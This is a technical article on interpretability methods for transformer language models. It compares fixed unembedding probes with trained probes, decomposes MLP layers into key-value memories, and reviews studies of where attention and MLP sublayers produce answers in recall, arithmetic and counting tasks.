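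This difference in depth doesn't show that the models represented the answers in earlier layers and converted them into output form later. The probe and the lens measured different things, and both readings were taken after Marín had added an answer to the input. The lens ended up favouring whichever answer he had added, so the models may have carried that token forward. Marín acknowledges this possibility and proposes adding an unrelated token as a control. His probes were also trained on at most 600 vectors, each with between 2,048 and 5,120 dimensions, so overfitting may have affected where the accuracy peaked.

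Two trained probes can also give different results. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 would choose, using vectors from the reasoning it writes before answering. A linear probe on one position at a time reached 31.85% accuracy at its best layer, barely above chance. An attention probe, which learns how to weight and combine the vectors from all positions so far, reached 87.98% at the same layer.

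The gap shows how much a probe can miss by reading a single position, as the fixed probe also does. It doesn't measure the effect of training, because Boppana and colleagues trained both probes. In a Transformer with several layers, the answer might first exist at an earlier position and reach the position being read only when a later attention layer copies it.

Boppana and colleagues also trained the attention probe on random labels and got 28.24%, about chance. They take this as evidence that the probe reads the answer without computing it. But if each question had its own random label, even a powerful probe would score about chance on new questions. Hewitt and Liang's control is stricter because its random labels follow a rule that a probe can learn and apply to new sentences.

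Even an accurate probe may find information that the model doesn't use. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, altered its internal vectors for one of them, and asked it which one. Early in the model's training, a linear probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

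The probe was also right 37.2% of the time before the model was trained, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. Random weights carry some traces of the altered sentence to the end of the prompt, and a trained probe can find them. A fixed probe can't be more accurate than the model at the last layer, because its reading there is the model's own answer.

A trained probe also may not identify the layers that matter most. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer Transformer on tasks such as picking the tallest of several people. When the model had to answer directly, trained probes for the answer became steadily more accurate with depth and peaked near the output. But interventions on the internal vectors had the most effect in layers 1 to 7. Those layers may supply information that later layers combine into the answer.

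### Reading the two curves together

A trained probe is most informative when compared with the fixed one on the same vectors and with the same set of possible answers. The comparison has four possible outcomes at each layer.

| Fixed probe | Trained linear probe | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No linear readout finds the answer at this position |
| Low | High | The answer is decodable but not yet in output form, or the probe is computing it |
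| High | High | The answer is in output form |
| High | Low | The probe's training has failed |

If the trained probe does worse than the fixed one, it had too little data or its training went wrong. A linear classifier can always match the fixed probe's accuracy by setting its weights to the unembedding matrix, with the learned scales and the subtraction of the mean folded in.

When the fixed and trained probes both have low accuracy, the vector may still determine the answer. For example, a vector that contains a data token and a task token determines the result, but a linear readout can't get every combination right. The same limit would explain why even trained probes failed before the last MLP layer in Exoo and colleagues' model of modular addition.

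When the trained probe scores high and the fixed one scores low, the researcher must still determine whether the model or the probe did the last step. Ramesh and colleagues' 12-layer model would let the researcher test this cleanly by leaving some pairs of a function and a data token out of the probe's training, then testing the probe only on those. Because the tables are arbitrary, a probe that had memorised the training pairs would have little basis for getting the held-out pairs right. A probe that had learned how the model represents the answer b would recognise b whichever pair produced it.

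If the trained probe's accuracy on the omitted pairs rose in an early block while the fixed probe's stayed low until a late one, the model would have looked up the answer early and changed its form later. If both probes' accuracy rose after the same late MLP layer, it would be much harder to argue that the answer was already present in earlier layers in a form the fixed probe couldn't detect.

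## How does it fit with reading MLP layers as key-value memories?

When the fixed probe's accuracy jumps after an MLP layer, we can credit only the layer as a whole. In Ramesh and colleagues' main model, an MLP layer has 480 hidden units, and any of them could have supplied the answer. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) provides a method for dividing the credit among the units, using the same unembedding matrix as the probe.

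### Splitting a jump among hidden units

The MLP layer computes W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which can be rewritten as a sum over its hidden units. Row i of W₁ is a vector kᵢ, called the key of unit i. The unit's activation depends on how well the input matches this key:

mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x + b₁ᵢ)

Column i of W₂ is the unit's value vector, vᵢ, which has the same length as the residual stream. Multiplying W₂ by the activations scales each column by its unit's activation and adds up the results. Leaving out the constant b₂, this gives

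MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ

The names "key" and "value" come from an earlier kind of network, the key-value memory, which compares an input with a set of stored keys and returns a weighted sum of the corresponding values. It uses a softmax to make the weights sum to one, and Geva and colleagues point out that an MLP layer differs only in lacking this softmax.

Unembedding is linear, so it can be applied to each term separately:

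W_U MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢ (W_U vᵢ)

The vector W_U vᵢ has one number for each token in the vocabulary and is the same for every input. Multiplying it by the unit's activation gives the unit's effect on every logit. Summed over all units, these effects equal the difference between the fixed probe's logits before and after the MLP layer. If the probe includes the final normalisation, the sum is exact only when both readings use the same scale factor.

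Suppose the correct answer is b, and an MLP layer has three neurons with activations of 2, 1 and 0.5. Per unit of activation, the first neuron adds 1 to the logit of b, the second subtracts 1 from the logit of a, and the third adds 1 to the logits of both a and c.

| | a | b | c | Lead of b over a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits before the MLP layer | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Unit 1 (activation 2) | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
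| Unit 2 (activation 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Unit 3 (activation 0.5) | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Logits after the MLP layer | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

The fixed probe's prediction changes from a to b, so its accuracy on this input rises from 0 to 1. b's score minus a's rises by 2.5, to which the three units contribute 2, 1 and −0.5. The gain in accuracy can't be divided in the same way. Units 1 and 2 are both necessary, since a would win by 1.5 without unit 1 and by 0.5 without unit 2. Crediting each with the accuracy lost by removing it would therefore count the single correct answer twice.

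To divide a jump among a layer's units over a whole dataset, a researcher can average each unit's effect on the answer's lead over the rival that was strongest before the layer. In the composition task, it is better to average separately for each pair of a data token and a function. A unit that supplies the answer for only one of the 210 pairs would have a negligible overall average, even if it produced the entire jump for that pair.

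### Matching keys with values

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model with 247 million parameters and 4,096 hidden units per layer, trained on over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They ran the training sentences through the model, recorded each unit's activation at every position, and kept the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each unit most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the sentence beginnings kept for ten randomly chosen units per layer.

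The students found at least one pattern for every unit. One unit in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 13 responded to text that stopped partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7". Patterns in layers 1 to 9 were mostly shallow, often just a shared last word, while patterns in the upper layers were more often about a topic. Units had 3.6 patterns on average, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the texts. But to count, a pattern had to appear in only three of the 25 texts, and only one student examined each unit.

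If a unit stores a pattern together with its continuation, its value vector should favour the token that comes next. To test this, Geva and colleagues took the text that activated each unit most and compared its next token with the top token of the unit's value vector. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate rose from layer 11 but peaked at only 3.5% of units, though this is still far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

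The match was better for value vectors that strongly favoured one token. Of the 100 vectors whose top token had the highest probability, 97 were in the upper six layers. For 46 of them, the top token was the next token in at least one of the 50 texts that most activated the vector's unit. One value vector in layer 15 favoured "part", which was the next token in 92% of its unit's top texts.

The units in the early layers may store continuations despite the low rate there. Geva and colleagues call their use of the output matrix at every layer naive, and suggest that lower layers may represent tokens differently. The fixed probe has the same weakness, so it can't show whether these units store no continuations or store them in a different representation.

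They also used 4,000 new texts to examine how the units combine. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's units were active on a typical text. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's output had a different top token from every value vector in the layer. A layer's contribution is therefore usually a blend of hundreds of units. When a value vector's top token did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time.

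Adding the MLP layer's output to the residual stream usually left the stream's top token unchanged. When the top token did change, the new one was rarely the token that the MLP output favoured when read alone. Geva and colleagues conjectured that the layer might work by veto, lowering the leading token's score so that another candidate could overtake it.

### Raising the answer or lowering its rivals

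Two years later, Geva and colleagues tested this conjecture on 2,000 texts, using the same Wikipedia model and a 24-layer GPT-2, and reached a different conclusion. They compared MLP updates that permanently made the model's eventual prediction the top token with updates that moved the leading token out of first place. For each update, they took the ten units with the largest contributions, measured as the activation times the length of the value vector, and calculated how much each added to the token's logit.

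| Model | What happened to the token | Highest | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Rose to first place and stayed | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 | Fell from first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| Wikipedia model | Rose to first place and stayed | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| Wikipedia model | Fell from first place | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

A few units strongly raised the tokens that rose, while the positive and negative effects on the tokens that fell roughly cancelled. Geva and colleagues conclude that MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens, so a leading token usually loses its place because others rise past it. The last few layers were an exception, with some units strongly lowering the leading token.

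This conclusion has two weaknesses. First, the ten units typically made up only about 5% of the layer's total contribution, measured the same way. Second, for the rising tokens in GPT-2, ten randomly chosen units added 0.01 each to the logit on average. If the other 4,086 units in the layer averaged the same, together they would add about 41, compared with 13 from the ten largest.

The second weakness is that raising a token's logit doesn't necessarily make the token more probable. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a unit that adds 5 to one token's logit and 6 to all the others makes the first token less probable. It is therefore easier to tell promotion from elimination by comparing each unit's effect on a token with its average effect on all tokens, as well as with its effect on the main rival.

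Geva and colleagues also had graduate students look for concepts among the 30 tokens that each value vector favoured most, in the Wikipedia model and the 12-layer GPT-2. One vector in GPT-2 favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The students assigned 55.1% of the tokens in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2 to a concept, compared with 22.7% and 16% for random vectors. These are percentages of tokens, not of value vectors, so a vector could have a clear concept in ten of its 30 tokens and no pattern in the rest.

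Geva and colleagues tested whether value vectors affect the output as their tokens suggest. They chose ten vectors that favoured words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed the activations of their units at 3 while GPT-2 generated text. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, as its perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3 (lower is better). When they selected the ten vectors by an automatic toxicity score instead, the share of toxic continuations fell only to 52.7%.

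The experiment shows that these vectors can push the output in the expected direction, but because Geva and colleagues set the activations themselves, it doesn't show that the model normally uses the vectors to avoid toxic text.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because their models each had fewer than half a billion parameters and most current language models use a different nonlinearity. But researchers still use the decomposition, and Ramesh and colleagues' probe comes from it.

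### The lookup table in the composition model

Ramesh and colleagues cite "Geva et al. (2022)" twice, once for fixing the probe to the unembedding layer and once for comparing the second MLP matrix to a lookup table. Their reference list identifies this as *LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), which presents a software tool built on the study of promotion. The citation still fits because the paper describes both the readout and the decomposition into units.

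For each layer of a GPT-2 model, the tool shows the top tokens before and after the MLP update, along with the ten units that contribute most. With the prompt "This book is for", the top tokens in layer 10 were still "the" and "sale". By layer 20, they were "beginners" and "anyone", and that layer's MLP reversed their order.

Ramesh and colleagues scored this readout against known answers and interpreted the reading before the MLP update as a test of the attention layer.

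The hand-built one-layer model shows what a literal key-value memory would look like. In the three-token example, the unit for a under F₁ has the value vector b − a − F₁. Adding this vector changes b's lead over a from −1 to 1, with half of the change from raising b and half from lowering a. Only one unit is active for each input, so that unit accounts for the whole change.

The example also shows that reading the value vector alone can mislead. F₂ leaves c unchanged, so the value vector for that pair is c − c − F₂ = −F₂, which does not contain the answer. The copy of c already in the stream becomes the top token when the unit removes F₂, so a researcher looking for a unit that promotes c would not find one.

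In the trained models, whenever a slot holds the identity function, attention can supply the answer by copying, and the MLP layer only has to lower the other candidates' scores. This elimination could therefore matter more in the composition task than in the language models that Geva and colleagues studied.

It isn't known whether the trained models have one unit for each pair. The main model has 5,760 hidden units across its 12 layers, far more than the minimum of 210, but training doesn't have to assign one pair to one unit. Several units could jointly handle many pairs. GELU, the nonlinearity in the trained models, also gives slightly negative activations for some inputs, which makes a unit subtract a little of its value vector.

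The decomposition could settle this. For each of the 210 pairs, a researcher would rank the units by their effect on the answer's lead and count how many are needed to account for most of the jump. If one or two units were enough, and they differed from pair to pair, the layer would resemble the hand-built table. If each pair needed dozens of units, many of them shared with other pairs, the layer would still compute the table, but no single unit would hold an entry.

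### What each method can locate

The fixed probe shows after which sublayer an answer becomes readable. If that sublayer is an MLP, the key-value decomposition can then show which of its units made the answer readable. The probe is the better starting point because it also covers attention layers and needs only one number per sublayer. Attention can be broken down in a similar way, and *LM Transparency Tool* (2024) describes software that attributes the change made by a block to individual attention heads and MLP units.

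The decomposition can also reveal activity that the probe doesn't detect. If one unit adds 4 to the answer's logit and another subtracts 4, the probe's reading stays the same. An MLP layer that doesn't improve the probe's accuracy may therefore contain units with large effects on the answer's logit.

Value vectors can be read without running the model. Geva and colleagues built a search index of the tokens that each vector in GPT-2 promotes, searched it for "software", "developer" and "engineer", and found two coherent vectors. For the prompt "My wife is working as a", the model's top tokens were "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress". After they switched on the units for these two vectors, the top tokens became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer".

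Both methods depend on the unembedding matrix, so both can miss an early lookup. If a unit in block 3 looks up b but writes it in a direction that the matrix doesn't read, and a unit in block 9 converts it to output form, the decomposition attributes the whole jump to the unit in block 9. Agreement between the two methods therefore isn't independent evidence that block 9 did the lookup.

Switching units off can reveal the earlier step. LM-Debugger lets a user set a unit's activation to zero and run the rest of the model. If zeroing the unit in block 3 removed the answer, that unit would matter even though its value vector appears unrelated to b. The key-value reading helps identify which late units to test, but finding the early ones takes a wider search.

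### Hidden units compared with sparse autoencoders

After 2022, many researchers stopped looking for meaning in individual hidden units, because a unit often responds to several unrelated things. They turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They hoped each direction, or feature, would correspond to one concept.

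Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether this extra network improves on the units themselves. They treated each hidden unit as a feature, with its value vector as the direction, and scored both kinds of feature on a standard benchmark, SAEBench. They used five language models, from Pythia-70M to Gemma-2-9B. The table gives some of the results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

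| Measure | All hidden units | Ten most active units only | Sparse autoencoder | Randomly initialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of explanation | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| Sparse probing | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.007 |
| Removing false correlations | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.004 |
| Share of variance reproduced | 1.000 | 0.160 | 0.699 | 1.000 |

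The ease-of-explanation test has a language model summarise the texts that activate a feature, then predict whether the feature will be active on new texts. Sparse probing tests whether a classifier can recognise a property such as sentiment from the features' activations. Absorption measures how much a simple concept is spread across many features. The metric in the fourth row measures how well features separate two things that often occur together, such as gender and profession.

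Ye and colleagues conclude that the two methods are about equally interpretable, though autoencoders do slightly better on some measures and hidden units do slightly better on absorption. The differences in ease of explanation are well within the reported uncertainty of about ±0.25. But a model with random weights scores almost as high as a trained one on the first two measures, so these scores may reflect little of what a model has learned. The autoencoder scored about four times as high as the hidden units on separating correlated concepts, but Ye and colleagues found this measure highly unstable.

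The last row matters for splitting a jump. Keeping only the ten most active units reproduced 16% of the variance in the layer's output in Gemma-2-2B and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B. In large language models, a list of the top ten units can therefore leave out most of what the layer wrote. A researcher should check how much of the answer's gain the listed units explain before naming them as its source.

One of the researchers also examined 50 hidden units and 50 autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B without knowing where each came from, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the hidden units and 35 of the autoencoder features. In the 2020 study, by contrast, every unit had a pattern. The two studies used different models and different standards. In the earlier one, three matching texts out of 25 were enough to count as a pattern.

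Ye and colleagues then compared the hidden units with the features of a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP layer using sparser activations. For 41% of the 9,216 hidden units, the closest transcoder feature had a cosine similarity below 0.3. For 66% of the 16,384 transcoder features, the closest hidden unit was also below 0.3. The comparison can't show whether the transcoder separated concepts that the units mix together or introduced features that the original layer doesn't use. One advantage of the hidden units is that their contributions add up exactly to the layer's output.

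### Is a hidden unit a memory?

Every MLP layer of this form is exactly a sum of activations times value vectors, whatever it computes, so the exactness isn't evidence that the units are memories. For example, a layer with two units can compute the absolute value of a number as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its keys are 1 and −1, and its values are both 1, but it would be odd to describe that as looking up stored answers. To show that a layer works as a memory, a researcher needs evidence about its units, such as distinct patterns that activate them and values that match those patterns.

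In language models, the low match rate between keys and values is a problem for this view, and so is the finding that a layer's top token usually differs from the top token of every unit in it. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that value vectors may take on new meanings in combination, but they defend studying them individually as a first step, partly because there are too many combinations to examine.

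The nonlinearity in current models also complicates the idea of a key. In the SwiGLU layers that Ye and colleagues describe, each unit compares the input with two vectors, and its activation is a product:

mᵢ = (gᵢ · x) × swish(kᵢ · x)

The swish function is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The first factor can be positive or negative, so the same unit may promote a token in one context and suppress it in another. Its value vector still has a definite effect on each logit per unit of activation, and the sum over units is still exact. But a list of the value vector's top tokens no longer shows whether the unit will raise or lower their logits.

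The case for a memory is stronger in Ramesh and colleagues' task, because the lookup tables follow no rule that the model could use to calculate their entries. But the argument that the MLP layer does the lookup in the one-layer model applies to the layer as a whole, and would hold just as well if every entry were spread over hundreds of units.

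## Do MLP layers also produce the answer in models trained on text?

In the synthetic task, the fixed probe's accuracy rose after MLP layers and rarely after attention. In models trained on text, MLP layers also produce the answer in arithmetic and in some tasks that apply a relation, such as mapping a country to its capital, but attention often produces it in factual recall.

| Task | Example | Models | What brings out the answer at the last position |
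|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple) | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | Attention more often than MLP layers |
| Relations | Poland to Warsaw, after one solved example | GPT-2 Medium | An MLP layer |
| Arithmetic | "226 − 68 =" | Llama-3-8B | MLP layers in the second half |
| Lists | Three cities in China | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mostly MLP layers |
| Counting letters | The p's in "apple" | Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B | Neither does so reliably |

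To get these results, some researchers unembedded the residual stream, some unembedded each sublayer's output alone, and some trained a probe. Letter counting is the only one of the five tasks with readings of the stream after both attention and MLP layers throughout the network, as in Ramesh and colleagues' experiment. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) shows both readings for the upper layers of two Qwen2 models, but only in case studies of single answers.

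### Factual recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, gave GPT-J and the largest GPT-2 about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. At the last position, they unembedded the output of every attention and MLP layer and checked whether its top token was the model's final answer.

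| Share of prompts where at least one output had the answer as its top token | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| MLP outputs | 31.3% | 41% |

Blocking the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") lowered attention's share in GPT-2 from 68.2% to 30.2%. These percentages come from reading each output on its own, so they don't measure gains in the fixed probe's accuracy. But they suggest that attention often supplies the answer directly, which it rarely seemed to do in the synthetic task.

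MLP layers still contribute a lot, but at the subject's last token rather than at the last position. Geva and colleagues also unembedded the vector there and measured what share of its top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose with depth to almost 50%. Setting ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero reduced it by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. Early MLP layers therefore add related information to the subject's vector, and attention later extracts the answer from it. A fixed probe at the last position would show only the extraction.

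Extracting the answer takes more than copying the top-ranked token from the subject's vector. In cases where an attention output ranked the answer first, the answer's average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000. Some heads also seem to store facts themselves. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights, applied to the embedding of one of the subject's tokens, placed the answer among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

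Models newer than GPT-2 and GPT-J may use attention and MLP layers differently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares the effects of interventions on these layers in several model families. It finds that early MLP layers are important for recalling facts in GPT-based models, but that factual associations are concentrated more in attention in Qwen-based models.

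### Applying a relation

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found a pattern much closer to the synthetic one. They gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 blocks, one solved example followed by "What is the capital of Poland?" At the last position, the top token was "Poland" from layer 15 through the attention step of layer 19, then became "Warsaw" after that layer's MLP.

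The same two stages appeared on average in several models and tasks, including capitalising words and putting verbs into the past tense. But the averages include only measurements taken after MLP layers, so we can't tell from them how often the change from the first stage to the second happened at attention instead.

When the prompt already contained the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", the top token became "Warsaw" at layer 16, and the "Poland" stage disappeared. Merullo and colleagues tested this difference by removing MLP layers from the top of the network downwards. They used two versions of questions about the colours of objects. In one, the solved example's answer was "silver", as the word appeared in the prompt, so the model only had to copy a colour. In the other it was "Silver", so the model also had to capitalise the word. After they removed 24 MLP layers from BLOOM,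 a model with 176 billion parameters, accuracy dropped by 17% on the copying version and by 73%, to 1%, on the capitalising version.

They also took the MLP output from a capital-city prompt and used it to replace the outputs of layers 18 to 23 on unrelated text. In the repeated sequence "table mug free China", this made "Beijing" the top token. Across all countries, the correct capital became the top token in 21.3% of cases, compared with 53.5% for capitalising and 7.8% for the past tense, so the effect was often too weak to determine the output.

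This experiment also limits what the MLP layer could have contributed. Apart from changes in the normalisation's scale, adding a fixed vector changes the logit of "Beijing" by the same amount whether the prompt mentions China or Poland, and the same is true of "Warsaw". The vector can raise capitals in general, but the preference for Beijing over Warsaw has to come from the rest of the stream, including the later attention layers' output. If the candidates were limited to capital cities, the fixed probe might find the right one before the MLP layer acts. In that case the MLP layer would be determining the kind of answer, but the usual accuracy curve would still make it look responsible for the whole lookup.

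The pattern appeared only for relations that pair each input with its own output. When GPT-2 Medium named a person's nationality or a country's official language, the person or country didn't first rise towards the top, although the model answered more than 70% of these questions correctly. The vector experiment also worked less well in GPT-J, except for capitalising. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) argues that such arithmetic works only in the part of the vector that represents meaning, because much of the rest represents things like spelling.

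### Arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied short calculations such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 blocks. Each number was a single token. They trained a linear probe at every layer and position to choose the result from 1,000 possible numbers. The probes were accurate only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

To find which components mattered, they used activation patching, replacing the activations of each attention head and MLP layer with those from calculations that had a different result. Only a few attention heads had much effect, and each copied information from one number or operator to the last position. Many MLP layers had a strong effect, and from layer 16 onwards only MLP layers mattered.

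They then kept the components that mattered and replaced all the others with their average activations. They scored the resulting model by comparing the correct answer's logit with the highest logit, on a scale where the full model scores 1 and a model with every component averaged scores 0. It scored 0.96. Because this experiment changes the model's activations, it is stronger evidence than the probe that MLP layers produce the answer.

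The probe's jump at layer 16 could have another cause, at least for addition. If a vector encodes the sizes of two numbers x and y, a linear probe can add them by giving each possible answer k the score

k(x + y) − k²/2

This score is highest when k equals x + y. If the sum is 5, for example, the answers 4, 5 and 6 score 12, 12.5 and 12. The probe could therefore become accurate as soon as attention brings both numbers to the last position. (This wouldn't work for the addition modulo 59 that Exoo and colleagues studied, where no linear readout can get every sum right.)

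The timing is consistent with this explanation. *All for One* (2025) examines sums of three numbers in Llama-3-8B and identifies heads in layers 15 and 16 that attend from the last position to each of the numbers. When it applies the unembedding matrix after each MLP layer, the correct answer is reliably among the top three tokens only from about layer 24, eight layers after the trained probe becomes accurate in Nikankin and colleagues' experiment. The two tasks differ slightly, but the gap could mean that the layers in between are still computing the result, or that they have computed it and are converting it to output form.

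*All for One* reports that the answer appears in the MLP readings before any attention head consistently predicts it. This fits the synthetic results, but each MLP reading includes everything in the residual stream, while each attention reading covers only one head. Reading the stream after attention would make the comparison fairer.

The MLP layers don't seem to store a separate entry for each calculation. Nikankin and colleagues reproduced most of the model's behaviour on each operator using about 200 hidden units per layer, or 1.5%. Many of these units responded to a broad pattern. For example, one unit in layer 24 was most active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158.

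Several such rules together can identify an answer that none identifies alone. If one unit promotes the numbers from 150 to 180 and another promotes the numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are promoted by both. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the most important units to at least one rule of this general kind.

### Counting letters

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers were evenly divided among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would be right a third of the time, and most models did about that well. Among the smaller base models, Qwen and Gemma mostly answered "1", while Llama spread its answers almost evenly.

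They unembedded the residual stream before each attention layer and before each MLP layer, giving two readings per block, as in the synthetic experiment. For about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, they calculated the probability of its chosen answer minus the probability of the correct one, rather than accuracy. The table shows how much this gap grew, in percentage points, at the last three sublayers they report.

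| Sublayer | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, second-to-last block | about 4 | negligible |
| Attention, last block | about 9 | about 0.2 |
| MLP, last block | about 8 | about 7.5 |

In Qwen, attention and MLP layers both moved the output towards the wrong answer, while in Llama almost all of the change came from the last MLP. An MLP layer that strongly affects the answer can therefore make it worse. Datta and colleagues conclude that late layers suppress a correct count. If so, it would be a problem for any interpretation that assumes the output gets closer to the correct answer as it passes through the layers.

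But the gap alone can't show that the correct count was ever ahead. If the early readings give all the numbers low probabilities, the gap starts near zero. On prompts chosen because the model gets them wrong, the gap must then grow as the model becomes more confident in its answer. Plotting the fixed probe's accuracy on all prompts would show whether the correct count led at any depth.

Datta and colleagues support their interpretation with trained linear probes, which they tested on words absent from the training data. At the word's last token, the probes recovered the count with over 80% accuracy at most layers. At the prompt's last token, where the model answers, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%.

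They trained a separate set of probes for each letter. A probe for "p" could therefore learn to count p's from information about the word's spelling, even if the model itself hadn't counted them.

### Questions with several right answers

A single correct token isn't a good target when a question has several valid answers. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They kept only the lists in which all three answers were correct, and unembedded the attention and MLP outputs just before each answer.

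In the middle layers, attention mainly raised the logit of the subject, such as "China". MLP layers then raised the logits of all three answers, including any that the model had already listed. From about layer 28, both attention and MLP layers lowered the logits of answers already given. When Yan and Jia prevented the last position from attending to the subject, the MLP layers raised the answers' logits less. Attention therefore delivers information that the MLP layers use, as in the synthetic task.

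This division is closer to Ramesh and colleagues' result than Geva and colleagues' 2023 study of factual recall is, although Yan and Jia also tested factual recall. The two studies used different models, prompts and measures. Geva and colleagues counted the outputs whose top token was the answer, whereas Yan and Jia averaged the answers' logits. In Yan and Jia's study, attention also raised the answers' logits more clearly for cities than for songs and films, so its role may depend on the relation.

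When a model lists several answers, the fixed probe could attribute an answer to the wrong kind of sublayer. Suppose the model has already listed Beijing and will list Shanghai next. An MLP layer raises the logits of both cities, to 6 for Beijing and 5 for Shanghai. If a later attention layer lowers Beijing's logit by 2, Shanghai becomes the top token, and the probe's accuracy rises only at the attention layer. Counting either city as correct would show when the MLP layer made a valid answer the top token, but not when the model ruled out the city it had already listed.

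Yan and Jia also acknowledge that they can't easily distinguish an MLP layer that recalls an answer from one that amplifies an answer already in the residual stream. The same uncertainty applies to any late gain after an MLP layer.

### Why the tasks give different results

The differences arise partly because a model can look up an answer before or after it moves the subject to the last position. For "Beats Music is owned by", early MLP layers can add information about Apple to the subject's vector, and attention can then bring it to the last position, so the answer becomes readable after attention. In GPT-2 Medium's capital-city task, attention first brings over "Poland", and an MLP layer then acts on it at the last position.

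Merullo and colleagues suggest that the second route occurs when the model hasn't been able to enrich the subject beforehand. MLP layers could be essential on both routes, but a probe at the last position would detect their contribution only on the second.

Both routes are also possible in the synthetic task if the model has more than one layer. Because the task tokens come before the data tokens, the model could apply a function at a data token's own position and then use attention to move the result. If the moved result were in output form, the probe's accuracy would rise after attention. Ramesh and colleagues rarely found such rises, which suggests that their models usually applied the function after moving the data token, or moved the result in a form the probe couldn't decode.

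Another difference is whether several functions share the same answers. All the bijections in the synthetic task have the same ten possible outputs, so adding separate contributions from the function and the data token can't solve it. In text, different relations often have different kinds of answers, and a sum can be enough:

| Contribution | Tokyo | yen | Paris | euro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "Japan" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
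| From "capital" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Attention can produce the answer by adding what it copies from separate words in the prompt. In Katz and Belinkov's example from GPT-2, the prompt was "The capital of Japan is the city of", and one attention layer raised the probability of "Tokyo" from under 1% to 25%. Of the layer's two largest heads, one favoured Japanese concepts and the other favoured the word "cities". Only "Tokyo" receives support from both "Japan" and "city".

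A simple sum fails when relations share answers, such as when one person was born in Paris and died in Rome, and another was born in Rome and died in Paris. The model then faces the same problem as with two bijections. Attention could still solve this problem by reading different information from the subject depending on the relation. Geva and colleagues found that critical information from the relation words reached the last position before information from the subject, so the relation could affect how later attention layers read the subject.

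### How the work changes with depth

The sublayer that brings out an answer may also depend on how deep in the network this happens. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, compared GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They propose four overlapping stages:

1. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. The layers up to about the middle build features from the context but make little progress towards the next token.
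3. Later layers turn these features into predictions.
4. The last layers remove some candidates and adjust the model's confidence.

Attention outputs were large relative to MLP outputs in the early layers, but this ratio fell with depth, and MLP outputs were largest near the end. Hidden MLP units whose value vectors strongly raised the scores of a small set of tokens were more common in the second half of the network, and their number peaked about 85% of the way through. In the final layers, units that strongly lowered the scores of a small set of tokens became more common.

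These stages could explain why sharp gains in accuracy tend to come late and after MLP layers. Most of the units that directly promote tokens are in late MLP layers, so accuracy could rise there even if earlier layers computed the answer. But Lad and colleagues averaged over ordinary text, and they caution that some kinds of token, such as those in factual recall, may be processed differently.

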